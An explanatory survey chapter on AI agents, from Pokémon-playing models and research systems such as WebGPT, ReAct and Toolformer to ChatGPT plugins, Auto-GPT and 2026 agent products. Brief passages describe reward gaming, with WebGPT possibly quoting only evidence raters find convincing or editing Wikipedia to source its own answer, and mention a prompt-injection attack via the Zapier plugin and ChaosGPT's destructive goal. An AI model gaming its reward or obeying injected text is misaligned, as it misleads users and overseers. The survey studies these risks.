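Gemini did well on tests with ordinary photographs but struggled to read the Game Boy's screen, so Zhang supplied the text. It also tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans when its record grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. This evidence, which *Gemini 2.5* calls anecdotal, suggests that a model can have room for a long record without being able to use it well.

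The most instructive errors were the ones Gemini wrote into its own notes. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard lets the player through in return for a drink from a vending machine, but in the later remakes he wants tea. Gemini mixed up the versions and spent many hours looking for tea, which does not exist in Blue. Google calls the general problem context poisoning. A false statement gets into the model's goals and summaries, and the model rereads it on later turns, acts on it and repeats it in new notes. This led Gemini to pursue impossible goals, such as making a guard move by walking in and out of a house. Voyager had some protection because it saved a skill only after a check, though the check relied on GPT-4's own judgement.

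For the second run, Zhang told Gemini to play as if it had never seen the game. This avoided several false memories but probably also kept it from using correct ones.

Gemini also played worse when its creatures were weak, which was when mistakes did the most harm. Its reasoning kept returning to the need to heal or escape, and for long stretches it stopped using the route planner. Google describes this as simulated "panic".

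### Long runs, ablations and repeated runs

The second Gemini run took half as long as the first, but it also used a newer version of the model and different instructions, so we can't tell how much the finished harness helped. Luck may also have helped, since Gemini needed 17 attempts to get two essential items from an area called the Safari Zone in the first run and five in the second.

An ablation can separate such causes because it removes one component and keeps everything else the same. Zhang removed the images during one part of the game, leaving only text, and Gemini played about as well as before. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark of several video games, found the same in Pokémon Red with three trials per setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3 with or without images. GPT-4o scored 41.7 with them and 38.9 without, a difference smaller than the variation between its trials.

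But researchers can only remove parts they have thought of, and they usually run short tests. Voyager's main comparison ended after 160 rounds, which left little time for a false note to spread through summaries of summaries. The long Pokémon runs revealed this problem, though nobody had planned to test for it. A completed run also proves that an agent can get through the whole game at least once, which tests of separate parts cannot show.

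However, the public runs are poor evidence for ranking models. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) point out in *The PokeAgent Challenge* that the runs used different games, harnesses and measures. For example, GPT-5 finished in 6,470 steps and Gemini 3 Pro in 173 hours, which can't be sensibly compared.

They therefore organised a competition with a shorter task, reaching and beating the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald. Agents received the screen and a few facts about their creatures. The average human player took 1 hour 22 minutes, and the best speedrunner 18 minutes. Leading models made almost no progress without a harness. Those in standard coding harnesses, such as Claude Code, lost track of where they were in the game. With a harness built for Pokémon, Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also finished, but its time varied from about 6.5 to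 almost 21 hours between runs, so a single stream could have given a time near either extreme.

The winning entry took 40 minutes and combined methods much like those of Voyager and VPT. A language model divided the route into goals and wrote a program for each, a neural network learned to imitate the programs, and reinforcement learning made the network faster. The runner-up used only reinforcement learning, with rewards for reaching milestones along the route. Learning by trial and error can therefore work in a long game if people place enough rewards in it. The best entry that relied on a language model throughout took 1 hour 29 minutes.

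Speed partly reflects how long a model takes to answer, because the game kept running while the agents reasoned. The fifth-place team used only 649 actions, compared with the winner's 1,608. But language models also did badly in a separate contest of Pokémon battles, despite knowing a great deal about Pokémon, and the top entries all used reinforcement learning or search. Karten and colleagues saw weaker models make a small mistake and then lose battles they could still have won.

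### Pokémon with more and less help in 2026

Agents finished several Pokémon games in 2026, but with very different amounts of help:

| Agent | Game | What the harness supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, on Anthropic's stream | Red | Helper tools, which changed between models |
| Jev | Red | A list of choices at each step, which another model kept improving |
| Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | Screenshots, with no maps or data from the game |

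Claude beat Pokémon Red after more than a year of attempts by successive models. *On getting unstuck* attributes this to gradual improvements in memory and spatial reasoning, and partly to tools, such as one for saving screenshots to look at later. According to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a change to the harness for version 4.7 let the model run from battles in fewer steps, which saved space in its memory. Its discussion warns that Pokémon is "not a rigorous benchmark", because runs are too slow and expensive to repeat with older models.

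Jev finished Pokémon Red on September 23, 2026, in under a week. It picks from a list of options; it is not a language model and cannot read the screen. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* reports that Claude Opus 5 watched the log and rewrote the options whenever Jev got stuck. The developer's record lists 474 changes to the harness, one of them made after Jev had walked into a closed door 53 times. In a different developer's first attempt, Jev chose which buttons to press itself and never left the starting town. Because Opus 5, the developer and viewers who sent in tips all contributed to the successful run, it is weak evidence about what Jev could do alone.

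Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed FireRed, a remake of Red, from screenshots alone, while earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools. This is a large advance on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which needed the screen as text. It also limits Karten and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from earlier models, that any progress requires an elaborate harness. Anthropic gives no success rate over repeated runs, so it is unclear how reliably Fable 5 can do this.

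A blogger who repeated the experiment, in *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, considers the result real but found that the model's reasoning used facts that were not on the screen. The harness gave Fable 5 no map, but the model had learned about the game in training. Gemini had lost many hours in Pokémon Blue because of that kind of knowledge. It believed that a guard wanted tea, which is true in FireRed, the game Fable 5 played, but not in Blue.

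## Laboratory experiments with browsers and tools

A search engine can correct the kind of false memory that misled Gemini in Pokémon Blue, and a calculator saves a model from guessing at division. Researchers measured how much such tools help in a few controlled studies between 2017 and 2023, before companies released assistants with similar abilities to the public.

### Web pages as a training environment

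Websites are awkward training environments because they change from day to day and don't provide a score. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) worked around both problems. Crowdworkers wrote questions that a person could answer on a real website, then recorded their own key presses and mouse movements while answering them. The researchers saved the web traffic so that agents could practise on an unchanging offline copy. The agents had only a keyboard and mouse, as in Universe, and learned from the recordings and by reinforcement learning.

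People had recorded solutions to these tasks, showing that humans could do them, but Shi and colleagues claim only that their agents could complete "a range" of them. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, explain why learning by trial and error was so difficult on the web. Booking a flight takes a long sequence of actions, and one mistake can ruin it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a 20-step form in only about 36% of its attempts (0.95²⁰). An agent that clicks at random may never complete one, so rewards are as rare as in Montezuma's Revenge.

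Better training closed some of the gap. *Learning to Navigate the Web* describes an agent called QWeb that reached 100% success on several difficult World of Bits tasks without any human recordings. Its training program generated simpler instructions for it to practise on. The test included forms with up to 100 elements, which allowed 14 million possible instructions. QWeb therefore had to cope with new instructions, though this is a smaller step than coping with new websites.

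### WebGPT and the best of 64 answers

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave a text-only browser to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could already read and write well. At each step, the model receives the question it has to answer, a summary of its earlier actions and part of the current page. It responds with one command, such as searching, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. When it stops browsing, it writes an answer from the passages it has quoted.

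GPT-3 did not know the browser's commands, so OpenAI trained it with the help of paid contractors:

1. The contractors answered questions using the same browser, and the model learned to imitate about 6,000 of these recordings. Most questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.
2. The contractors compared pairs of answers, about 21,500 in all. A reward model, which is a network that predicts human judgements, learned from about 16,000 of these comparisons to give any answer a score.
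3. For each new question, the largest version of WebGPT browsed and answered 64 times, and the reward model picked the answer with the highest score.

The difference between two scores gives the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

Judges preferred WebGPT's answers to the contractors' 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, with ties counting as half. The 56% result is more informative because WebGPT and the contractors both gave sources that judges could check, whereas many Reddit questions had attracted only a few careless answers. It is still a rough measure, since two contractors who judged the same pair agreed only 73% of the time.

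Picking the best of 64 answers made a large difference. Judges preferred it to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time. If the formula above holds across both comparisons, the imitation model alone would have beaten the contractors only about 37% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model helped less. Judges preferred its answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time, and it added little when combined with selection. Nakano and colleagues suggest that it helps to visit many websites and judge the results afterwards, though this requires 64 attempts at every question.

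A smaller test measured how much looking things up helped. The researchers trained GPT-3 to answer trivia questions either on its own or with WebGPT's findings. It answered 58.7% correctly without the findings and 69.5% with them. On questions that didn't overlap with the training set, its accuracy rose from 39.0% to 52.4%.

WebGPT did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. This was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. When asked whether a wish made in a dream will succeed, WebGPT repeated a claim from an unreliable source that the power of thought can make wishes come true. GPT-3 avoided many such errors when given a cautious prompt, but only by answering "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions.

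The wording of a question may also affect the accuracy of the answer. Nakano and colleagues wrote 60 questions about conspiracy theories and popular misconceptions. Questions that took the false belief for granted, such as why the government faked the moon landing, tended to produce more inaccurate answers than neutral or sceptical questions did. The sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

The training method may encourage this kind of error. Contractors judged whether the sources supported an answer but did not research the question themselves, so the model could earn a high score by quoting only evidence they would find convincing. As with the targets in the boat race, the reward was easier to measure than what the designers wanted.

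### Reasoning between actions with ReAct

A model often answers better if its prompt contains examples that reason step by step. But if it gets a fact wrong early, the rest of its reasoning may build on the mistake. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions, so that it could check facts as it went.

In their notation, the agent's possible actions A grow to

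Â = A ∪ L

where L is everything the model can write. A thought from L changes nothing in the environment. It joins the text that the model reads before its next step, so it can influence what the model does.

ReAct needed no training in its main form. The researchers gave PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, a few examples that people had written. One example asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an ancient episode of mountain building, extends into:

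| Thought | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the area first, then its elevation | Search for "Colorado orogeny" | A description that doesn't mention the eastern sector |
| The eastern sector is missing | Look for "eastern sector" on the page | It extends into the High Plains |
| The elevation of the High Plains is needed | Search for "High Plains" | The name has two meanings |
| The American region is the right one | Search for "High Plains (United States)" | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
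| This answers the question | Finish with "1,800 to 7,000 ft" | |

Yao and colleagues used HotpotQA and Fever to compare ReAct with prompts that contained the same examples but left out either the thoughts or the actions. HotpotQA consists of questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles. In Fever, the model must judge whether a claim is true, false or impossible to decide from Wikipedia.

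| Method | HotpotQA, exact answers | Fever, correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Reasoning alone | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Acting alone | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Best combination of ReAct and reasoning alone | 35.1% | 64.6% |

ReAct did better than acting alone on both tests, but worse than reasoning alone on HotpotQA. The best combination of the two methods on HotpotQA started with ReAct. If the model found no answer within seven steps, it switched to reasoning alone, generated 21 answers and chose the most common one. Its score was still far below the 67.5% that specialised systems achieved after training on the task.

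The researchers read 50 correct and 50 incorrect attempts by each method to find the sources of error. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone. ReAct often got stuck repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% of its failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. Access to Wikipedia had replaced one kind of error with others, which explains why the overall scores were so close.

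Written reasoning helped much more in tasks that required a sequence of actions. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, the agent has to find objects and complete tasks such as examining a sheet of paper under a lamp. With its best set of examples, ReAct succeeded in 71% of 134 new games, compared with 45% for an agent that acted without written reasoning. That agent lost track of what it had already done. In WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real product listings, ReAct bought a product that met every requirement 40.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% without written reasoning and 59.6% for human experts.

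The ALFWorld result depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. ReAct's success rate ranged from 48% to 71% across six sets of examples and averaged 57%. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance to examples that closely resemble the test task, rather than to the alternation of thoughts and actions. It found that even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could affect the results. The similarity can't fully explain ReAct's advantage over acting-only prompts in the original comparison, because those prompts used the same examples with the thoughts removed. But dependence on similar examples is a serious problem for reliability, since a real user's request may look nothing like them.

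ReAct also gave people a new way to correct an agent, by editing its written reasoning. In one failed ALFWorld game, a person deleted a false sentence from the agent's reasoning and added hints to a later thought, and the agent then completed the task. Nobody could have corrected the Atari player this way, because its network produced only numbers. ReAct shows only one example of such a correction, so it is unclear how often these edits would work.

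### Toolformer and self-made training data

WebGPT's recordings and comparisons took about 5,000 hours of human work, based on the average times that Nakano and colleagues report. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) needed only a few written examples for each tool. It used GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search engine and a system that answers factual questions.

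GPT-J suggested tool calls at places in ordinary web text where they might help. Software ran the calls, and a filter kept those whose results made the next words easier to predict. The researchers then inserted the remaining calls into the text and trained GPT-J on it.

The filter relies on the model's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that actually come next:

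L(z) = −Σ wⱼ · log p(xⱼ | z, earlier text)

Here z is any extra text placed in front of the passage, xⱼ is one of the tokens that follow the call, and wⱼ is its weight. The first token has a weight of one third, the fifth has one fifteenth, and later tokens don't count. The filter keeps a call if

min[ L(no call), L(call without result) ] − L(call with result) ≥ τ

where τ (tau) is a threshold that the researchers set for each tool. The comparison includes the call without its result because a question can itself contain a hint. The tool's answer has to help more than the question does.

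One of the texts gives the length of the Nile. GPT-J suggested a question about this length, the tool returned 6,853 km, and the call scored 2.08. Invented probabilities show how such a score could arise. Suppose only the next token counts, and GPT-J gives the correct number a probability of 0.05 with no call, 0.06 with the question alone and 0.48 with the answer. The losses are then 3.00, 2.81 and 0.73. The score is the smaller of the first two losses minus the third, or 2.81 − 0.73 = 2.08. The correct number is eight times as likely with the answer as with the question alone, so the call passes a threshold of 1.

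A medical text said that 85 patients, or 23%, had been admitted to hospital, and that 65% of those had a heart condition. GPT-J suggested dividing 85 by 23. The result, 3.70, did not help predict "65%", and the call scored −0.02. The filter is sometimes wrong. A search for "Fast train success", from a website's slogan, returned an article about a pop song but still scored 0.92.

Schick and colleagues tested the trained model with its tools switched on and off, so the comparison isolates the effect of the tools. They also tested GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger and had no tools.

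| Test | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer, tools on | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing factual statements (T-REx) | 34.9% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Arithmetic word problems (ASDiv) | 14.8% | 40.4% | 14.0% |
| Questions about dates (Dateset) | 5.9% | 27.3% | 0.8% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 46.7% | 48.8% | 65.9% |

Tools helped a small model most when they supplied what it lacked, such as the result of a calculation or today's date. They helped little with trivia questions. The search engine often returned poor matches, and Toolformer could not rephrase a search or look through more results.

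Toolformer was also worse at choosing when to use a tool than its scores suggest. Under normal settings, it made calls for only 8.5% of one set of web questions and scored 19.3%, barely above the 18.9% it got without tools. When the researchers changed the software to start a call whenever the token that begins one was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, Toolformer made a call for every question and scored 26.3%.

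### Short tasks with nothing at stake

These comparisons are good evidence that tools correct some errors of fact and arithmetic, because only the model's access to the tool changes. But most of the tasks were short. Toolformer could make only one call per question, and its training data contained no examples of feeding one tool's result into another, such as checking the date before searching for a footballer's current team. ReAct stopped after seven steps on HotpotQA, and fewer than 1% of its correct answers needed all seven. WebGPT could take 100 actions, but it only had to produce a single answer.

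The language models could do little damage in these experiments because WebShop sold nothing and WebGPT's harness only allowed it to search and follow existing links. Nakano and colleagues point out that a model able to fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a source for its own answer, and that reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behavior if the model ever happened to try it. The experiments therefore provide no evidence of how the models would have behaved with access to forms or a working payment button.

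The models encountered false information, as WebGPT's answer about wishes shows, but the researchers did not plant pages instructing the models to disobey their users. WebGPT's harness removed some unwanted content, including links to Reddit and Quora, to stop the model from copying answers. In such an environment, an agent can learn to quote web pages well without learning to tell the information on a page from commands it should follow.

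### Synthetic tools in 2025 and 2026

Developers now train models on far more tools than Toolformer's five. *SENTINEL* (2026) explains that human recordings of tool use are expensive to collect, so synthetic data has become common. Language models generate fictional services and tasks, and developers train agents on them.

*MidTool* (2026) describes a typical training sequence for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models first continue their general training on a data mixture designed to teach tool use. They then learn from 100,000 examples of tool use and, in some versions, train by reinforcement learning in 526 synthetic environments. AlphaStar also learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, but its examples came from people.

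Reinforcement learning works here only if software can check whether the agent has succeeded. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) describes simulated tools that change a stored record when called, so software can verify the changes. For a restaurant booking, the software could check that the record contains a table for two at the right hour. This is more objective than asking people which answer they prefer, but it can miss harm that the record doesn't capture. The paper also reports that the developers of Kimi K2, a large language model from China, used a tool simulator to produce training examples.

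Another method, Firefly, explores real services first and then writes tasks to fit the results, so each task has a solution. SENTINEL adds tasks that target the agent's current mistakes, much as AlphaStar's exploiters looked for weaknesses in its main agents.

In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) used language models to create 73,883 tools and 79,925 tasks with checkable results. Several Qwen3 models scored higher after training on them, including on tests with real services. The researchers claim only that the skills "may transfer to some real environments". Language models also simulated and validated the tools, so an error these models share could pass through every stage.

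Variety seems to matter more as training data grows. For *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), Szot, Abnar and colleagues trained 849 models at Apple, varying the number of tools, tasks and databases. With larger data budgets, adding different tools and databases improved performance on new tests more than adding tasks did. The CoinRun agents likewise needed thousands of different levels before they could handle new ones.

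## The record of deployed assistants, from ChatGPT plugins and Auto-GPT onward

In March 2023, language models with tools moved from laboratory tests to ordinary users. OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to outside services through plugins on March 23. A week later Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released a free program called Auto-GPT. Its users gave GPT-4 a goal and left it to pursue that goal over many steps, instead of asking for one thing at a time as they did with ChatGPT plugins.

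The record of these products consists mostly of launch posts, reviews, user counts and shutdown notices. Users chose their own tasks, and nobody counted the successes. The record is therefore better evidence of what companies let assistants do and what people wanted from them than of how reliably the assistants worked.

### How a plugin answered a request

OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) describes a design that needed no new training for each service:

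1. A developer built an interface that other software could call and described it in OpenAPI, a standard format for listing what a service accepts and returns.
2. The developer added a manifest, a short file with the plugin's name, the address of the interface description and the login method. It contained one description for people and another for the model. In OpenAI's sample, a to-do list, the model's version was "An app for managing a user's TODOs".
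3. The user chose which plugins to switch on for a conversation, up to three according to MIT Sloan.
4. ChatGPT's software put the documentation for those plugins into the text the model received.
5. The model decided whether a request needed a plugin. If it did, the model wrote a tool call and answered from the result, as in the restaurant example.

Toolformer had to train on examples of every tool it used. With plugins, a developer could add a tool by writing some text, so the store could grow to just over 1,000 plugins. But the model often had only that text to guide its use of the tool. If a user enabled both Expedia and KAYAK, the model had to choose between the two travel services based on their descriptions.

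The first twelve partners for ChatGPT plugins were Expedia, FiscalNote, Instacart, KAYAK, Klarna, Milo, OpenTable, Shopify, Slack, Speak, Wolfram and Zapier. OpenAI itself hosted a web browser and a code interpreter, which let the model write and run Python programs.

### The limits at launch

OpenAI restricted each kind of tool differently. The browser could send only GET requests, which fetch pages, so the model could read a shop's website but not submit an order form. WebGPT had much the same restriction. The code interpreter ran programs in a sandbox, closed off from other systems and without internet access. Plugins from other companies could take what OpenAI called "safe, constrained actions", and only when the user explicitly asked. OpenAI first released plugins to a small group because its testers had found ways to misuse unprotected plugins, such as sending fraudulent emails.

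The browser and sandbox limits applied regardless of how the model behaved. Even if the model wrongly tried to submit a form, it could not. Such limits are a stronger control than an instruction in the prompt, which the model may misinterpret or fail to follow.

These limits were weak because each covered only one tool. Zapier's plugin connected ChatGPT to Gmail, Google Sheets and other apps, so a model that could not fill in a web form could still work with a user's email. By May, Willison (2023) had reported an attack that exploited this.

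### Why plugins disappeared

In *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*, Habib summarised a spring 2023 meeting between Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a group of developers. Habib's company later removed the text at OpenAI's request, but the article-saving service Readwise has a copy. According to the summary, Altman said that usage of plugins other than browsing suggested they lacked product-market fit, meaning too few people wanted them. He thought many developers who had asked for their apps to be inside ChatGPT really wanted ChatGPT inside their apps.

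These are one participant's notes, not a transcript, though they match what some users reported. Willison used browsing and the code interpreter every day but had found no third-party plugin that he kept using.

In *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, Rickard offered several possible reasons for the low usage. GPT-4 might be choosing the wrong plugins or failing to chain several calls reliably, or perhaps nobody had built a really useful plugin yet. Willison also quotes him as arguing that chat is the wrong interface, because people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website. Either an unreliable model or an awkward interface would lead to low usage, so we can't tell from Altman's remark how well the model used plugins.

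In November 2023, OpenAI introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that anyone could set up without writing code, and took plugins off ChatGPT's home screen. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs* reports that the company emailed plugin developers just before Christmas, asking them to turn their work into GPTs. Users could not start new plugin conversations after March 19, 2024, and could continue old ones only until April 9, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a post on OpenAI's forum.

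Some developers suggested in Gizmodo that the replacement was worse, and one called plugins "superior to Custom GPTs". Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* reports that OpenAI claimed "full feature parity". GPTs could still call outside services through a feature OpenAI named actions. Because OpenAI kept this technique when it withdrew plugins, the withdrawal is poor evidence that tool calls didn't work.

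### The loop in BabyAGI and Auto-GPT

BabyAGI appeared around the same time as Auto-GPT. Its creator, Yohei Nakajima, was an investor and not primarily a software developer (Fortune, 2023). He set out to build an autonomous startup founder and realised only after publishing the prototype that it would work better as a general agent for carrying out tasks.

The user gave BabyAGI an objective and a first task. The program took the first task from its list and prompted the model to complete it. It stored the answer, prompted the model for new tasks based on it, had the model reorder the list, and repeated the process. Nakajima's original version could only produce text. If a task was to email a supplier, it wrote the email but could not send it. Other developers soon made versions that could act outside the program.

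Auto-GPT acted from the start:

1. The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals.
2. The program sent GPT-4 the goals, a list of available commands and a record of earlier steps.
3. GPT-4 replied with its reasoning, a plan and one command, such as searching the web, saving a file or running code.
4. The program carried out the command. By default it first asked the user for approval, though a "continuous" mode skipped this.
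5. The program stored the result and sent GPT-4 the updated record, until GPT-4 declared the work finished or the user stopped it.

Agents like Auto-GPT write their own prompts and feed the responses back into the model, as the software company SEP explained at the time. ReAct had already alternated between reasoning and actions. Auto-GPT applied the same idea to any goal a user could type, but it had no limit like ReAct's seven steps, and nobody checked that the goal was achievable.

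### Loops, false facts and a missing question

Users soon reported recurring problems with Auto-GPT. It repeated subtasks, apparently because it lost track of what it had already done, and it presented invented information as fact. Because it relied on its own feedback, an early mistake could affect every later step, much as Gemini's false belief in a tea item did in Pokémon Blue. When a Wired reporter asked it for a public figure's email address, it failed to find the right one.

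Auto-GPT had little working memory. The standard version of GPT-4 could process about 8,000 tokens at a time, or roughly 6,000 words, which had to include the agent's goals, its commands, the record of its earlier steps and its reply. If each step added 1,000 tokens to the record, the agent would have to start dropping or compressing material within about eight steps. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, blamed this limit when such agents strayed from their tasks.

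The reviewer for Tom's Hardware tried both agents and could not find "a single practical use case where they do a good job". He also complained that Auto-GPT asked no clarifying questions. Suppose someone asks for a report on the best headphones but has only $100 to spend. An agent that doesn't ask about the budget may run twenty sensible searches and write a useless report. By default, Auto-GPT let users approve or reject each command, but this would do little to correct a misunderstood goal, because each search looks reasonable by itself.

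Reviews like this can't establish whether Auto-GPT failed half the time or nearly always, because a reviewer tries a few tasks, usually once each, on software that may change the next week. But several people independently reported the same faults, which is good evidence that the faults were common.

Auto-GPT nonetheless had 44,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub after seven days, according to *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023). Users can star a program without running it, and Xiao judged Auto-GPT unsuitable for real-world use. Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI* was more hopeful, describing such agents as a possible major milestone. People were probably responding to what the loop might do with a better model. Investors put $12 million into Richards's company that October.

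One user set up a version of Auto-GPT called ChaosGPT with the goal of destroying humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted hostile remarks on Twitter. The episode attracted a lot of attention, but it shows only that the program accepted an alarming goal and made no progress towards it.

### What fifty steps cost

Auto-GPT was free, but its users paid OpenAI for every call to GPT-4. Analytics India Magazine gives the 2023 prices as $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output, and takes 50 steps as an average task. If each step sends 7,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, which just fills GPT-4's window, the cost is

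50 × (7 × $0.03 + 1 × $0.06) = 50 × $0.27 = $13.50

Input accounts for $10.50 of this. OpenAI's interface did not store earlier calls, so the program had to resend the goals, the commands and the record at every step. Habib's notes also mention developers complaining that they paid repeatedly for the same conversation history.

The magazine quotes one user who was disappointed that Auto-GPT had "wasted $10 of API access". At $0.27 a step, $10 pays for 37 steps. If an agent completed one in four 50-step tasks and the user had to pay for the failures, each success would cost $54. A loop could cost even more, because a user who had left the agent to work alone might not notice it until the bill arrived.

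### ACT-1 and the rabbit r1

Some companies wanted a model to operate ordinary apps and websites instead of calling special interfaces. Adept, a San Francisco startup, demonstrated such a model, ACT-1, in September 2022. In Adept's videos, a user typed a request and the model clicked through a property site or updated a sales database. The company never made ACT-1 widely available, and in 2024 Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and several of his colleagues.

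In January 2024, Rabbit announced the r1, a $199 handheld device, and promised that its "large action model" would use apps on the owner's behalf. When the device shipped, it worked with only a handful of services, including Spotify and Uber, and many reviewers found it unreliable even with those.

A demonstration can prove that a system completed a task once. Viewers do not see the failed attempts or the tasks the company chose not to film, and customers will ask for many of those tasks.

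### What replaced the early products

| Product | Introduced | Early limit it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Function calling (OpenAI) | June 2023 | Plugins worked only inside ChatGPT |
| GPTs (OpenAI) | November 2023 | Users had to choose plugins for each conversation, and building one required code |
| Model Context Protocol (Anthropic) | November 2024 | Developers had to connect a service to each company's assistant separately |
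| Operator (OpenAI) | January 2025 | ChatGPT's browser could read pages but not click buttons or submit forms |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI) | February and April 2025 | The code interpreter worked in a sandbox, away from the user's own projects |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | July 2025 | Browsing, running code and using connected accounts were separate modes |
| OpenClaw (open-source project) | 2026, under that name | The assistant waited for the user to open a conversation |

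With function calling, a developer describes some functions to the model, and the model returns the name of one and the values for its inputs. The developer's program then controls whether the function runs. Altman thought developers had wanted a model inside their apps all along, and function calling comes close to that.

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a shared format that lets a service list its tools so that any compatible assistant can call them. Connecting 5 assistants to 20 services separately takes 100 connections. With a shared format, developers need 25, one for each assistant and one for each service. OpenAI had predicted such open standards in its plugin announcement, and it adopted MCP in 2025, according to Drag's *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*. An assistant still has to choose a tool from its description, so MCP alone did not solve the problem of picking the wrong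 one.

Operator used websites as people do, by looking at the screen, moving a mouse and typing, like the agents in Universe eight years earlier. This removed the need for a plugin, but also much of the protection that fetch-only browsing had given. To compensate, OpenAI had Operator ask for confirmation before steps such as placing an order or sending an email. Users could now get more done, but safety depended partly on the model recognising which steps needed confirmation. Operator's model completed 38.1% of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use on which people scored 72.4%.

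ChatGPT agent absorbed Operator's functions in July 2025, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* (2025). As safeguards, the agent paused at logins so that the user could take over the browser, and it required the user to watch on some sites. Subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan could start 40 tasks a month. On the same page, OpenAI also advises against open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything," which is almost exactly the sort of goal people had hoped to give Auto-GPT.

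Coding agents became the most widely used of the successors. They read and change the files in a project, run the program, and use the error messages to try again. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) note in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the results of software work are comparatively easy to verify. A coding agent can run a test, whereas Auto-GPT had to judge for itself whether a report on headphones was any good. Voyager also used error messages to correct the programs it wrote for Minecraft.

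OpenClaw is the closest descendant of Auto-GPT. It is free, runs on the user's own computer, and works with language models from several companies. Users send it requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and it can also start work on a schedule. It keeps notes in files from one day to the next, which addresses Auto-GPT's forgetfulness. OpenAI enforced the plugin limits of 2023 on its own servers, but the owner of the computer decides which files and accounts OpenClaw can reach, so its limits vary from user to user.

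### More withdrawals, and the return of plugins

OpenAI retired Operator after about seven months and ChatGPT agent after about a year. It then told users that Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent, would end on August 9, 2026, and that it was moving the browser's functions into ChatGPT. In May 2026, Atlas had 20.3% of measured web traffic from agents, behind Perplexity's browser Comet at 47%, according to HUMAN Security figures reported by PPC Land. OpenAI was mostly merging its browser agents, so a list of its discontinued products would overstate how often they failed.

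The main successor is ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes an agent that breaks a goal into steps and can work on it for hours, producing documents, spreadsheets and small web apps. Auto-GPT was meant to do this too, but users of ChatGPT Work can answer the agent's questions, change its direction and approve important actions while it works. OpenAI reports that its own finance team cut month-end accounting from days to hours. The company chose this example and gives no comparison with a team working without the agent.

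GPTs are now on their way out as well. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* sets December 11, 2026 as their standard retirement date and directs their creators to plugins. OpenAI has reused the old name for a package that can combine written instructions with connections to outside apps. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* shows how far the launch limits have loosened:

- ChatGPT uses an installed plugin whenever it seems relevant, although the user can still name one.
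- Some plugins can start a task when something happens, such as a change to a document. The user agrees to this beforehand and need not be present.
- Plugins can change data in outside services as well as read it, subject to approval settings for each app.
- In a company, administrators decide who can install plugins and which actions they allow.

In 2023, the limits were the same for everyone. Now they depend on settings, so a careless administrator can give an agent much more access than a careful one would. More people use the new plugins than Altman's remark would have suggested, at least in some companies. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that 21% of active users at the tenth of firms that use AI most heavily use plugins each week, compared with 9% at typical firms.

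### Who uses agents in 2026

Fortune (2026) reported that Codex had more than 1.6 million weekly users in March 2026. By July, OpenAI claimed 10 million users for Codex and ChatGPT Work combined. The Next Web's *OpenAI's agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) notes that this figure is the company's own estimate and does not count paying customers or completed work. Altman had also repeatedly reset usage caps to encourage people to try the agents, which may explain some of the growth.

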